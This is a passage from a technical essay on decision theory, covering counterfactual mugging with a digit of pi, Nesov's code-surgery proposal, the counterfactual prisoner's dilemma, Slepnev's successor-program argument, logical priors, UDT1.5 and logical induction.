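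The coin and the digit still differ in a way that Chris Leong (2020) describes in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*. Someone who does not know how the coin landed lacks information about the world, and we can construct a consistent world for each outcome that fits everything she knows. If she does not know the digit, she lacks only processing power, and one of the two worlds she considers contains a contradiction that she has not found yet.

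### No place for the other digit

The world program for Nesov's version looks like this:

```
def world():
    pays = (agent("even") == "pay")
    if digit_of_pi(10000) % 2 == 0:
        return -100 if pays else 0
    return 10000 if pays else 0
```

The digit is 8, so the last line never runs. An agent that searches long enough for proofs proves that paying leads to −100 and refusing leads to 0, so it refuses. If we change the index to 10001, where the digit is 5, only the last line matters. Paying on "even" then leads to 10,000, so the agent adopts that policy. The program has a constant in place of the coin. A modeller could add two factors of 0.5 by hand, but the model would then describe an ordinary coin toss.

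In provability logic, let D mean "the digit is even" and A mean "the agent pays". The outcomes, from best to worst, are ¬D ∧ A ($10,000), ¬A ($0) and D ∧ A (−$100). PA proves D by calculation, which makes ¬D ∧ A a contradiction. Suppose the agent considers paying before refusing. Its first test, whether paying provably leads to $10,000, shrinks to □¬A, and if that test fails, the agent ends up refusing. The whole procedure comes to

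A ↔ □¬A.

The agent pays if and only if PA proves that it refuses. If PA did prove this, the agent would pay, and PA could verify the payment. PA would then prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses. So if PA is consistent, the agent refuses, and the $10,000 plays no part in its reasoning.

In an FDT graph, a node for the digit can carry a probability of 0.5, and the agent then pays, as it does with a coin. But an agent that has calculated the digit seems to have every reason to replace the 0.5 with 1. The graph also has no rule for what else changes when someone alters a mathematical node. If the 10,000th digit were 7 instead of 8, the graph would not determine whether pi would be slightly smaller or would no longer be the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, or whether a working program that calculates pi would print 7 or 8. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty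 about supposing that an agent's program returns something it does not. They ask which laws of logic this violates and how the violation affects other statements, and they are not sure that these questions are meaningful.

### The predictor's own impossible question

When the problem uses the 10,001st digit of pi, which is odd, the predictor has to decide whether to hand over $10,000 by determining whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. It can't determine this by predicting what the agent will actually do, so the predictor itself has to evaluate a counterpossible.

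*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev 2012) discusses a related puzzle in which the agent can calculate the digit after it hears the offer. A reader objected that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is even. The predictor could ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned, but that question is about an agent with faulty arithmetic. If the agent does not check, the predictor can lie to it. The reply conceded the point, noting that each parity looks equally impossible from a world where the digit has the other, so formulating the problem may be about as hard as solving it.

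The problem also requires one supposition inside another. An agent that knows the 10,000th digit is 8 has to consider a world where it is odd, and it cannot rely on the predictor's actual source code to learn about that world, because the predictor might not exist there or might not play this game. If the predictor does play, it must suppose that the digit is even, and this second supposition has to lead back to the actual world. Otherwise, the predictor will evaluate a choice other than the agent's. This is easy with a coin, because changing tails to heads and then back to tails leaves everything as it was. Nobody has shown that the same holds for suppositions about arithmetic. Even if it does, the agent still needs a logical prior to weight the two worlds.

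### Surgery on the agent's code

Nesov's proposal is that the predictor edits the agent's program. Suppose the agent calculates digits with a procedure Pi(n) and follows this strategy:

```
if is_odd(Pi(n)): give(100)
```

For n = 10001 the call returns True, so the agent would give $100 if asked. The predictor replaces the whole call with False and runs what is left:

```
if False: give(100)
```

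This program pays nothing, so the agent does not receive the $10,000. If the agent's code paid whenever the call returned False, the agent would receive the money. The edited program is an ordinary program that differs from the original in one place. It contains no contradiction, because it does not imply that the calculation of pi yields a different digit. Nesov says we do the same thing with a physical coin when we imagine an agent that remembers tails instead of heads.

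A coin's outcome enters the program as an input, so the predictor knows where to intervene. The parity of a digit might not appear in the code as a separate expression, especially if a programmer has obfuscated it. Nesov answers that the meaning of the question determines where to intervene, since a question about the nth digit is a question about whatever the agent uses to work it out. This is plausible if everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure. But an agent could calculate the digit with two formulas and compare the results. It could even try to derive a contradiction from the supposed digit and the rest of its knowledge, then pay if it finds one and refuse otherwise. If the predictor's intervention is not thorough enough to prevent this, the agent collects $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even.

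Wei Dai asked whether Nesov would also pay if the predictor used the 10,000th positive integer, or 0, and how anyone would compute what an agent does if 0 is odd. Nesov replied that the 10,000th digit is independent of most of what the agent knows, while the parity of small numbers pervades its knowledge, so surgery on them is much harder. He saw this as a difference of degree. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The school method gives 38, but an agent that multiplies in binary may never look up 3 × 3. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", since the supposition has meaning only once someone has located the fact in a particular system.

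Wei Dai's main objection is that if the result depends on where the predictor cuts, there is no objective answer to what an agent with given source code would do if the 10,001st digit were even. The answer depends on the predictor's more or less arbitrary code. An agent that knew this code, and expected a large enough reward, would rewrite itself so that the predictor computed the profitable answer. Wei Dai concludes that if such problems are allowed, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent, because for any algorithm, some predictor would make the agent want to replace it.

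One could reply that this standard is too high. A predictor that rewarded every program with an even number of characters would also make agents want to rewrite themselves, and that would not discredit how they make decisions. But if surgery is arbitrary in the same way as these rewards, Nesov's problem cannot show that an agent ought to pay.

Wei Dai also suggested that the problem, read in this way, is about uncertainty over one's own source code. His first version of UDT assumed that an agent knows its code with certainty, but it cannot if the predictor simulates an edited copy. When its parity check returns "even", it may be the original agent facing an even digit, or the edited copy while the real digit is odd. It therefore does not know the parity, and at even odds it should pay. Wei Dai had not worked out the details, but he liked that this reading does not require that a logical truth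 could have been false.

This reading changes the reason for paying. In the original problem, the agent pays although it is certain that the coin landed tails. Here it pays because it may be the copy whose answer earns the $10,000, and even a causal decision theorist could accept that reason if it cares about the original's money. The reading also requires a predictor that simulates the agent, because one that only reasons about the agent's code creates no copy that the agent might be.

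Nesov replied that he would no longer separate logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the output of one's own code. A formal system is in effect a program that the agent can run, and the agent can have a program's source code without knowing how the program behaves. Until it knows, it can treat either result as a hypothesis. Nesov admitted to serious gaps in his understanding. He explains why a digit is open before the agent calculates it, but gives no clear reason to keep treating it as open afterwards.

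### False announcements and random indices

Wei Dai noted that a related question, what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even, does have an objective answer. The predictor only has to run the agent's program on that input, whether or not the announcement is true. Leong defends this reading with the example of a driver who will take a traveller stranded in a desert to town only if the traveller is going to pay on arrival. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would not pay never reaches town, so asking what he does there has no clear meaning. We can still ask how he responds to an input that represents being in town, and UDT already describes agents as maps from inputs to outputs.

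The false announcement makes the problem well defined, but an agent that can calculate the digit can avoid the dilemma by paying only if the announcement is false. For the 10,000th digit, the announcement "even" is true, and the agent keeps its $100. For the 10,001st, the predictor runs the program on the false announcement, the program detects the error and pays, and the agent receives $10,000. The proof-based agent follows this policy in the world program above, so its refusal is not a mistake on this reading. Nesov's surgery is meant to block the policy by making the agent's own calculation return the false parity too.

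For an agent too slow to calculate the digit, the announcement is like a coin toss, and at even odds the policy of paying looks good. Programs and formulas cannot represent such an agent.

Nesov also considered treating the index of the digit as the random variable. Suppose the predictor draws an index and asks for $100 if the digit there is even. If it draws 10001, it can consider what the agent would have done at 10000, where the digit really is even, so no one has to suppose anything impossible. If the draw is equally likely to give an even or an odd digit, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, and all the models can handle the problem. But the uncertainty is now about a physical event, the draw, and the arithmetic only converts the drawn index into even or odd.

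An agent can apply this idea even when it knows the index, by asking why the predictor chose that number. If the predictor tends to use the first digits of enormous powers, Benford's law makes small digits more common, and the chance of an even digit is about 39%. If it tends to use digits of pi, the chance is about one half. A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought this history was essential, because the predictor can influence the outcome by selecting the digit but cannot influence a quantum coin toss. When someone proposed a single world program with the millionth digit written into the predictor's code, he answered that he would need to know where the program came from. That is reasonable, but the program's origin gives the agent a probability only if something else could have been chosen, and Nesov's problem stipulates the digit.

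### Preferring the shorter proof

Another suggestion in that discussion was for the predictor to examine the procedure that returns the digit separately from the rule that turns this result into a payment. A reply generalised this and proposed that when a false "if" part implies two incompatible results, one should accept the conditional with the shorter proof. Suppose the millionth digit is odd, and the agent's code pays whenever its parity check returns "even". Proving "if the digit is even, the agent pays" requires only reading that part of the code, whereas proving "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay" requires calculating a million digits and using the contradiction with the assumption that the digit is even. The predictor accepts the shorter proof and treats the agent as paying.

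The rule does what surgery was supposed to do, without requiring the predictor to edit anything. An objector asked why the agent should lose money if the parity of the digit has a very short proof and the agent cannot arrange a shorter proof that it pays. The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple statements about the agent. If the coin were as trivial as 1 = 1, nobody would have committed in advance to pay, so it is unclear whether an updateless agent should pay. This restricts the problem to facts that are hard to settle, but how hard they are depends on what an agent already knows. Another participant observed that adding theorems as axioms shortens some proofs more than others, so different agents would regard different conditionals as natural.

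The counterexample behind Troll Bridge also shows that a short proof can support a bad conditional. A new form of Wei Dai's objection applies too, because two programs that behave identically can have proofs of different lengths, so an agent might want to rewrite itself just to shorten a proof.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev 2013) reports attempts to do better, mostly by Slepnev and Paul Christiano, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One attempt gave every theory, including inconsistent ones, a quality between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the theory passes a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement had the same quality as the best theory containing it. "If A, then B" counted as true if "A and B" had the same quality as A, which means roughly that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B. But PA remains consistent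 whether one adds the statement that PA is consistent or its negation, so the definition made PA counterfactually imply both.

They then replaced the choice of the shortest proof with a weighting. Imagine generating random proofs, with long ones less likely, and discarding the invalid ones. Among the proofs that start from "the agent does a" and end with a payoff, the share that ends with payoff u is the probability of u given a. If the mutually exclusive conclusions have proofs of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, and P(L) is the weight of a proof of length L, the first conclusion gets

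P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …).

If each extra line halved the weight, for example, a proof 20 lines longer than its rival would count about a millionth as much. The method also works in an inconsistent theory, such as PA plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. That theory proves everything, but most of its absurd conclusions require the long calculation that exposes the contradiction. The weighting makes the shorter-proof rule less brittle, but the resulting probabilities still depend on how one writes the proofs.

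### Two worlds without a digit

Existing models can solve a version of the problem that leaves out the digit. It has two world programs, each with access to the other's source code:

```
def world_1():
    return -10 if agent() == "pay" else 0

def world_2():
    return 100 if agent() == "pay" else 0
```

In the first world, the agent decides whether to pay the predictor $10. In the second, the agent makes no decision, and the predictor pays the agent $100 if the agent would pay in the first. By stipulation, the agent cares equally about both worlds and maximises the sum of its payoffs. Paying is then worth $90 and refusing $0, and both results have short proofs in PA or provability logic.

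The stipulations remove both difficulties. The predictor in the second world asks about the first world, which is a consistent program, and the problem specifies that the two worlds have equal weight. An agent facing Nesov's predictor has only one world program and has to find the second world and its weight itself.

Abram Demski, commenting on Leong's post, recommended a card game as a less contentious example. Alice receives a card that is either High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows Low cards, she loses nothing on Low, but Bob can infer a High card when she doesn't show it, so she loses $1 on High and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents either way. Hiding Low cards therefore costs her 25 cents when the card is Low and saves her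 75 cents when it is High, which is why Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

Demski makes the card a logical coin by having a pseudorandom number generator deal it, and stipulates that neither player can predict the generator. Bob needs to know only Alice's strategy for each card, so no one has to ask what she would do if arithmetic were different. Leong replied that in a one-shot game Alice has little reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is a powerful predictor, but he agreed that Bob always predicts something coherent. The game depends on the players' ignorance, because if Bob could run the generator, he would know the card whatever Alice did, and she would gain nothing by hiding it.

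### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and Slepnev independently devised the symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging, in which the reward on each outcome depends on what the agent would have done on the other. Its name is the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, and the agent has four policies:

| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
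| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The agent that sees heads and the one that would have seen tails face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other's choice is held fixed, each saves $100 by refusing, but if both refuse, they get nothing instead of $9,900. Leong takes this as evidence against considering only the outcome that actually occurred.

Demski was not persuaded that the example shows so much. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also gets $9,900 if it believes that its choices on heads and tails are strongly correlated, because paying is then evidence that it will actually receive the reward. It need not care about the world where the coin landed differently, so it can consistently pay here and refuse in the original mugging. Leong later suggested asking for $200 on tails instead of $100, so that the agent could not automatically infer one choice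 from the other. Always paying would still bring $9,900 or $9,800, but with $10,000 at stake, the two choices would probably remain correlated.

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong replaces the reward with a threat. The predictor tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the situation and asks for $1. If the sealed prediction is that the agent would have refused, the predictor does $1 million of damage to the agent. One commenter said he would refuse because his counterfactual self does not exist and so cannot be punished. This is a mistake, because the damage is done to the real agent even though the prediction is about a hypothetical case. Another commenter pointed out that the change turns a bribe into extortion, which some people think an agent should resist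 even when resisting leaves it worse off. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody would ever find out and that the predictor would never do it again.

A side bet can turn the original mugging into a sure gain too. Before the toss, an agent that will pay if the coin lands tails can bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads it receives $10,000 and loses the bet, and on tails it wins the bet and pays $100, so it gains $4,950 either way. Whatever bet a refusing agent makes, a paying agent can choose one that leaves it $4,950 better off than the refusing agent on both outcomes. But this requires the agent to know about the game before the toss, and committing to pay at that point is uncontroversial anyway.

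Leong argues that the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma carries over to a digit of pi. The predictor runs the agent on the announcement of the opposite parity, and an agent that always pays gets $9,900, while one that never pays gets nothing. He sees no real difference between how we make the two cases coherent. The world program for the 10,000th digit reveals one:

```
def world():
    cost = 100 if agent("even") == "pay" else 0
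    reward = 10000 if agent("odd") == "pay" else 0
    return reward - cost
```

The best policy here is to refuse on "even" and pay on "odd", which earns $10,000. An agent that can calculate digits can earn the same amount for any index by refusing when the announcement is true and paying when it is false. With a coin, no policy can guarantee more than $9,900, because the agent has only the predictor's word for how it landed. Code surgery could restore the dilemma by removing the agent's independent check, but the result would again depend on where in the code the predictor intervenes. For an agent too slow to check, Leong's comparison holds, and always paying beats never paying. Demski's objection also holds for that agent, since it can pay here, where it will actually receive a net $9,900, and still refuse Nesov's predictor, who offers it nothing once the digit is even.

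## Writing a successor that will know the digit

An agent that is too slow to calculate a digit of pi, and thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, has reason to adopt the policy of paying. An agent that knows the digit is even seems to have no such reason. Vladimir Slepnev combined the two cases by letting a slow agent write the program for a fast one.

### One bit and one bet

Slepnev first gave the argument in a comment on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a puzzle about whether two agents should honour a trade they would have agreed to before either knew a digit of pi. He expanded it in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* The predictor makes the same offer as before, but now uses the millionth digit of pi.

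1. An agent with a good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to doing.
2. An agent can commit itself by writing the program that will make the decision.
3. Suppose an AI writes such a program, P, to face counterfactual mugging on the digit. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives P's winnings.
4. The AI has only one bit to supply: does P pay if the predictor asks?
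5. Answering yes amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so the AI accepts it and P pays. By the first step, the AI should also pay if it later gains the computing power itself.

If the argument works, a reflectively consistent agent needs a logical prior. This prior assigns weights to mathematical claims, including false ones, and the agent keeps using those weights even after it could work out which claims are true. An updateless agent already weights the two outcomes of a coin toss this way. The logical prior would encode how much the agent's creator cares about each version of arithmetic.

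To P, the predictor seems to be demanding $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. P would be paying to help a copy of itself in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. Slepnev found this conclusion startling, and he acknowledged that the argument might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty.

### Which step to reject

The first step has no general proof. When a reader of Slepnev's post asked for one, another replied that an environment could always punish agents for making commitments. It seems plausible that committing never hurts unless the environment punishes commitment itself, but nobody in the discussion could prove this narrower claim. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time.

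One commenter under Dai's post thought the first step ignored what the agents know in common. Two agents who see a coin land differently can decide as one if each sets aside how it landed, which is the only thing that distinguishes them. They don't have to go back to what they knew earlier. With a digit of pi, both can do the same calculation, so they share knowledge of the digit and can use it. They would then agree on the policy that is best given the real digit, and refuse if it is even.

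Dai answered with a case in which the predictor explains the game before the agent can calculate the digit and offers to replace the agent with a program that will go through with the deal. At even odds, the agent seems right to accept the offer. A theory that favours refusing the deal later has to explain why accepting the offer was a mistake. The commenter changed his mind several times and finally admitted he no longer knew the right decision.

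The fourth step can also seem too quick, since P could calculate the digit and act on the result instead of following a fixed instruction. Slepnev at first conceded that this objection was fatal. He withdrew the concession after another reader pointed out that the predictor asks for payment only if the digit is even, so "pay if asked" already means "pay if the digit is even". The objector accepted this point but argued that P could then infer from being asked that the digit is even and that paying is worth −$100, so the AI should set the bit to "refuse".

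This disagreement exposes a gap in UDT. An ordinary updateless agent works with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where it is in that collection. When it sees tails, it learns nothing about how much the heads world matters. But an agent can learn from a calculation which worlds belong in the collection. Reaching one branch of a policy then changes the value of the other branches, and UDT has no rule for handling that change.

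Someone replied that the two kinds of uncertainty are easy to convert into each other. Suppose a safe holds an ordinary object, and the safe's combination is the answer to a hard calculation. Not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer. This shows less than it seems to, because it compares ignorance of mathematics with ignorance of what the worlds contain. UDT was designed for ignorance of one's place among those worlds.

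Many people would first object that if the digit is even, no world exists where it is odd, so nothing there can be worth $100. One commenter called a prior over mathematical statements a type error. On this view, statements are part of how an agent describes things. The agent can care about the structures that statements describe, but no structure contains a wrong digit of pi.

The objection is convincing from P's side but has less force from the AI's, because the AI does not have to value impossible worlds. It cares about the actual world, does not know which digit that world has, and chooses the bit with the higher expected payoff. P's apparent concern for a false arithmetic is a by-product of that choice. According to a comment in the same discussion, logical priors are probably the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but Dai was asking the much harder question of which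 decision theory he himself should follow.

One could accept the argument for writers of programs but hold that an agent should ignore only its observations when it chooses a policy, and use everything it calculates. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in a mugging on a digit, but it could write a special successor if it expected one, and such muggings may be rare. However, the agent would not be reflectively consistent, since it would sometimes want to replace itself. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) is part of a debate about whether the benefits justify this inconsistency. Soto grants that an agent that simply wants to maximise expected value under its prior should be updateless. But he suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they could never escape a bad prior.

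Scott Garrabrant defended paying without appealing to impossible worlds. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) recounts his argument that such problems arise because someone simulates the agent. The agent may be inside the simulation, where someone has tampered with its arithmetic so that the digit looks even. It would want to pay in the simulation and refuse in reality, but it cannot rely on its own calculation to determine which it is in. Garrabrant recommends following the policy the agent would have endorsed beforehand, without assigning a probability to being in the simulation. Like Dai's reading of Nesov's edited copy, this argument works only if the predictor simulates the agent.

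Someone who accepts all six steps must still decide whose ignorance counts. If the AI had calculated the digit an hour before writing P, it would have written a program that refuses. If it had been too slow to determine whether 17 × 23 is odd, it would have written one that pays when the problem depends on that fact instead. The moment when the AI stops thinking and starts writing permanently fixes P's behaviour, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one moment over another.

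### A bet without a predictor

P would be a poor program if it always ignored the digit. If somebody offers it the plain bet from the fifth step, with no prediction involved, P can calculate the digit and accept only if it is odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* therefore sets two tests for a decision theory. Its agent should pay in a mugging on a digit of pi, but calculate the digit when someone offers it a plain bet.

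The AI can compare three programs before it knows the digit. Each cell gives the payoff if the digit is even, the payoff if it is odd, and the average if both are equally likely.

| Program | Plain bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Decline or refuse | $0, $0, $0 | $0, $0, $0 |
| Accept or pay | −$100, $10,000, $4,950 | −$100, $10,000, $4,950 |
| Calculate, then accept or pay only if odd | $0, $10,000, $5,000 | $0, $0, $0 |

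Calculating the digit is the best choice in the plain bet, by $50 on average, but earns nothing in the mugging. If the digit is odd, the predictor considers what the program would do if the digit were even, and in that case the program would find an even digit and refuse. The zeros are correct only if the predictor supposes the digit is even throughout, including in the program's own calculation. A predictor that only made a false announcement would pay the calculating program $10,000, as in the previous section.

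A logical prior has to pass both tests, so the agent can't refuse to learn mathematics. It has to judge programs by its original uncertainty and, while still uncertain, recognise that a program that does the calculation will get the right answer.

### Weighting arithmetics that contain mistakes

Benja Fallenstein proposed a concrete logical prior in 2012. A "logical world" labels every sentence of PA up to some enormous length as true or false, in any combination, however absurd. The prior is built by listing an even larger number of PA's theorems, discarding every world that one of them refutes, and giving the remaining worlds equal weight. The probability of a sentence is the share of remaining worlds that label it true.

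The set of worlds is finite, so a program could in principle calculate these probabilities. Fallenstein's agent uses them to find the expected payoff of each policy. It also follows a version of the self-contradiction rule, adopting any policy to which it gives probability zero. If PA is sound, it never has to act on that rule, because the division into really true and really false sentences is never ruled out.

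Fallenstein used equal weights as a placeholder and said that one should not use them for counterfactual mugging. Little was known about how the probabilities behave as the limits grow, or how much they depend on how one encodes sentences. With limits as large as Fallenstein's, the list of theorems settles the millionth digit of pi, so the prior would be certain of it. For the prior to be uncertain about the digit, the list must stop before the proof that settles it. The size of the list therefore represents the moment when the AI starts writing.

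At the 2013 MIRI workshop, Slepnev, Christiano and others began from a different construction, which Fallenstein and Christiano had devised for consistent theories. It starts with no axioms and considers every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise a coin toss decides whether to add the axiom or its negation. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has some chance of arising. But once a theory contains enough arithmetic, it settles every digit of pi, so coin tosses don't decide the digits.

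The workshop participants therefore replaced consistency with local consistency. A theory is locally consistent if it has no short proof of a contradiction, for some fixed meaning of "short". A theory that asserts the wrong value for a distant digit can still be locally consistent, because exposing the mistake takes a long calculation.

This attempt failed because the process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines. Adding an axiom A to the theory might produce a contradiction in 900 lines, and adding its negation might do so in 950. Together the two proofs refute the theory, since either A or its negation must hold, but the combined proof runs to about 1,850 lines, so the theory still counts as locally consistent. Neither A nor its negation can be added, and the process has no next step. The participants considered revising the earlier probabilities, but they could not guarantee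 that each statement's probability would settle instead of oscillating forever.

Their second attempt, the "quality" scores from the previous section, avoided building a theory step by step. The scores treat false arithmetic as a matter of degree, because a theory with one remote mistake fails few consistency tests. They failed as a source of conditionals because they only measure how well statements fit together, and two incompatible additions to PA, such as the statement that PA is consistent and the statement that it is inconsistent, can fit equally well.

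### Choosing a program instead of an action

The third attempt used random proofs, with more weight on short ones. As the previous section noted, this method also works in inconsistent theories. An agent can therefore assign weights to several theories T₁, T₂, …, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". It picks a theory at random according to these weights, then picks a random valid proof in that theory. The weights on the theories serve as the logical prior.

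An agent that uses this prior to choose an action directly passes only the first test. With equal weight on the two theories, the expected value is $4,950 for accepting the plain bet and $0 for declining it, so the agent accepts. It doesn't calculate the digit first because calculating is not one of its actions.

To fix this, the workshop notes borrow an idea from Dai's UDT2, in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of a value to return. Call the agent A and the world program U. For each candidate program B, the agent estimates the payoff with

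P(U() = u | A runs B) = P("if A runs B, then U() = u") / P("if A runs B, then U() = v", for some v).

On the right, P is the probability that a randomly sampled proof establishes the statement in quotation marks. The fraction is thus the share of proofs that link running B to payoff u, among all proofs that link running B to some payoff. The algorithm, which Slepnev named UDT1.5, searches for the B with roughly the highest expected payoff, runs it and returns its result. A passes any observation it receives to B.

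In the plain bet, B is the program that calculates the digit and accepts only if it is odd. In the theory where the digit is odd, there is a fairly short proof that B wins $10,000. B's calculation returns the parity of the digit, an axiom states that this parity is odd, so B accepts and wins. In the theory where the digit is even, a similar proof shows that B declines and gets $0. Neither proof includes the calculation. If the proofs are about equally long, B is worth $5,000, and UDT1.5 ranks it above accepting blindly. In the mugging, the same reasoning values the program that pays at $4,950 and the calculating program at $0. UDT1.5 therefore passes both tests, given suitable weights.

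Sampling finitely many proofs is enough to estimate the probabilities to any desired precision. If the agent uses PA as its only theory, the algorithm seems to agree with earlier versions of UDT. But the workshop notes do not specify how to choose the theories or their weights. In the example, giving each parity a weight of one half has the same effect as writing two factors of 0.5 into the world program by hand.

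Choosing a program also requires more of an agent than choosing an ordinary policy. If the agent is uncertain only about coin flips, it can write its policy as a table that lists an action for every observation, and its later self only has to look up the entry. If the agent expects to learn mathematics, it must hand control to a program that will know things it doesn't, and it must judge that program without being able to work out what the program will do.

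### A market in mathematical statements

Slepnev's fifth step requires an agent that bets on digits as if they were coins, although standard probability theory does not permit this. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the usual conditions for a coherent assignment of probabilities to statements. A trivial truth has probability 1, logically equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and

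P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of PA assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves, because given those axioms each theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth. The agent is therefore already certain of every digit of pi, including those nobody will ever calculate. It can be uncertain only about statements that PA leaves undecided.

Logical induction replaces coherence with a weaker standard. Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three co-authors introduced it in 2016. A program lists theorems, and an algorithm assigns a probability to each statement and revises it over time. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is an efficiently computable strategy for buying and selling these tickets at the current prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited money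 without risking unlimited money.

The algorithm simulates all the traders and combines them, with suitable weights, into a single "trading firm". If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too. Traders must shift gradually between buying and selling as a price changes, rather than switching abruptly at a threshold such as 60%. Under this restriction, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the firm makes no bets. The algorithm finds these prices and announces them. The firm therefore never profits, so none of the traders can exploit the prices.

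The result for digits of pi is close to what Slepnev needed. If a logical inductor kept pricing tickets on "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for ever more distant digits, a trader could sell each ticket and earn about 20 cents on average. The price therefore approaches one tenth for digits too distant to calculate, and by the same reasoning the price of a ticket on "this digit is even" approaches one half. The odds come from patterns that the traders detect, so a modeller doesn't have to supply the odds. The inductor also assigns high probabilities to many theorems long before the theorem-lister reaches them, and eventually has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

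All these guarantees hold eventually, with no deadline for any particular statement. The algorithm also cannot be told to look for evidence about the one statement a decision depends on. The larger difficulty for a successor is that the inductor keeps learning. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, considers the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi. After ten steps, an inductor gives it about even odds. After 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the probability is close to 0 or 1, because some traders have calculated the digit and moved the price. An agent that uses current prices in the mugging refuses to pay once its traders have done this calculation, which its earlier self would have wanted to prevent.

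The agent also cannot suppose that it does not know the digit. The calculation took place inside the traders, so it did not enter the inductor as a separate piece of evidence that the agent could remove. After the calculation has returned 0, there is no reasonable way to find out what the inductor would have believed if the result had been 1.

One suggestion was to show the inductor no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not preserve its ignorance. A powerful inductor of this kind favours sequences that short programs can generate. A short program can generate the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it usually requires a longer one. The inductor therefore learns the later digits as part of a pattern, even if it does not identify the pattern as arithmetic. *Doubts about Updatelessness*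 reports that thinking through this case made its author less confident that full updatelessness is achievable.

Benson-Tilsen describes what is missing as a "thin" prior, which would represent the consequences of policies and allow the results of long calculations to be used, without incorporating those results itself. He contrasts this with a "small" prior, which an agent computes once and then uses to decide which calculations to run next. A small prior, which is close to what UDT1.5 uses, would probably give a stable agent, but often we could say only that the agent does whatever looked best at one early moment. Choosing a policy from an inductor's early prices is an attempt to use a small prior, and is discussed in the section on early policy selection.

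### The guess, the coin and the match

Even a thin prior might not be enough to make a decision. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. Most people say it would still have landed tails if you had guessed tails, because the guess does not affect the coin, so they hold the coin fixed when they imagine changing the guess.

Now let X = A XOR C, where A is the guess and C is the coin, so X is true when the two differ. If the coin is fair and independent of the guess, X is also equally likely to be true or false whatever you guess. In the actual case the guess and the coin differ, so X is true. If we change the guess and hold X fixed, the coin must change too, and we conclude that it would have landed heads.

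This is silly for a real coin because we have a causal model in which the coin lands the same way whatever anyone guesses, and X is merely a comparison made afterwards. A joint distribution doesn't include that causal information. It lists only the probabilities of the four combinations of guess and coin, where C and X have exactly the same relation to A.

A logical inductor gives a joint distribution over mathematical statements but no causal model. Let A now be "the agent pays" and C "the digit is even", and suppose the agent regards them as independent, with even odds on each parity. In fact, the digit is even and the agent refuses. If we hold the digit fixed, paying would have cost $100. If we instead hold fixed that A and C have different truth values, the digit would have been odd if the agent had paid. An agent that reasoned in the second way would think it could change pi by handing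 over money, but its probabilities do not rule out that reasoning.

We could hold the simpler statement fixed if someone supplied an ordering of statements from simple to complex. Without one, X is no more compound than C. X combines A and C, but we could equally take A and X as the basic statements and define C as A XOR X.

Conditional probabilities are also a problem when an agent almost never takes an action, because an inductor then has little basis for estimating the result. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses a remedy in which the agent tries every action at random with some small probability. Such an agent learns to take a $10 bill over a $5 bill in all but a small share of rounds. But random trials can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. The agent can also then take each action either as an experiment or as a deliberate choice, and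 what it learns from one may not apply to the other.

### Updating on the existence of a proof

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* tries to replace the prior that UDT1.5 used. The new prior generates random sentences of arithmetic and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is eventually accepted. No program can always decide whether sentences are consistent with PA, so the construction uses GLS, a modal logic of provability, for the check. GLS treats most of arithmetic as opaque but includes the principle □φ → φ, which says that whatever PA proves is true. A program can decide every question in GLS, which makes the prior computable.

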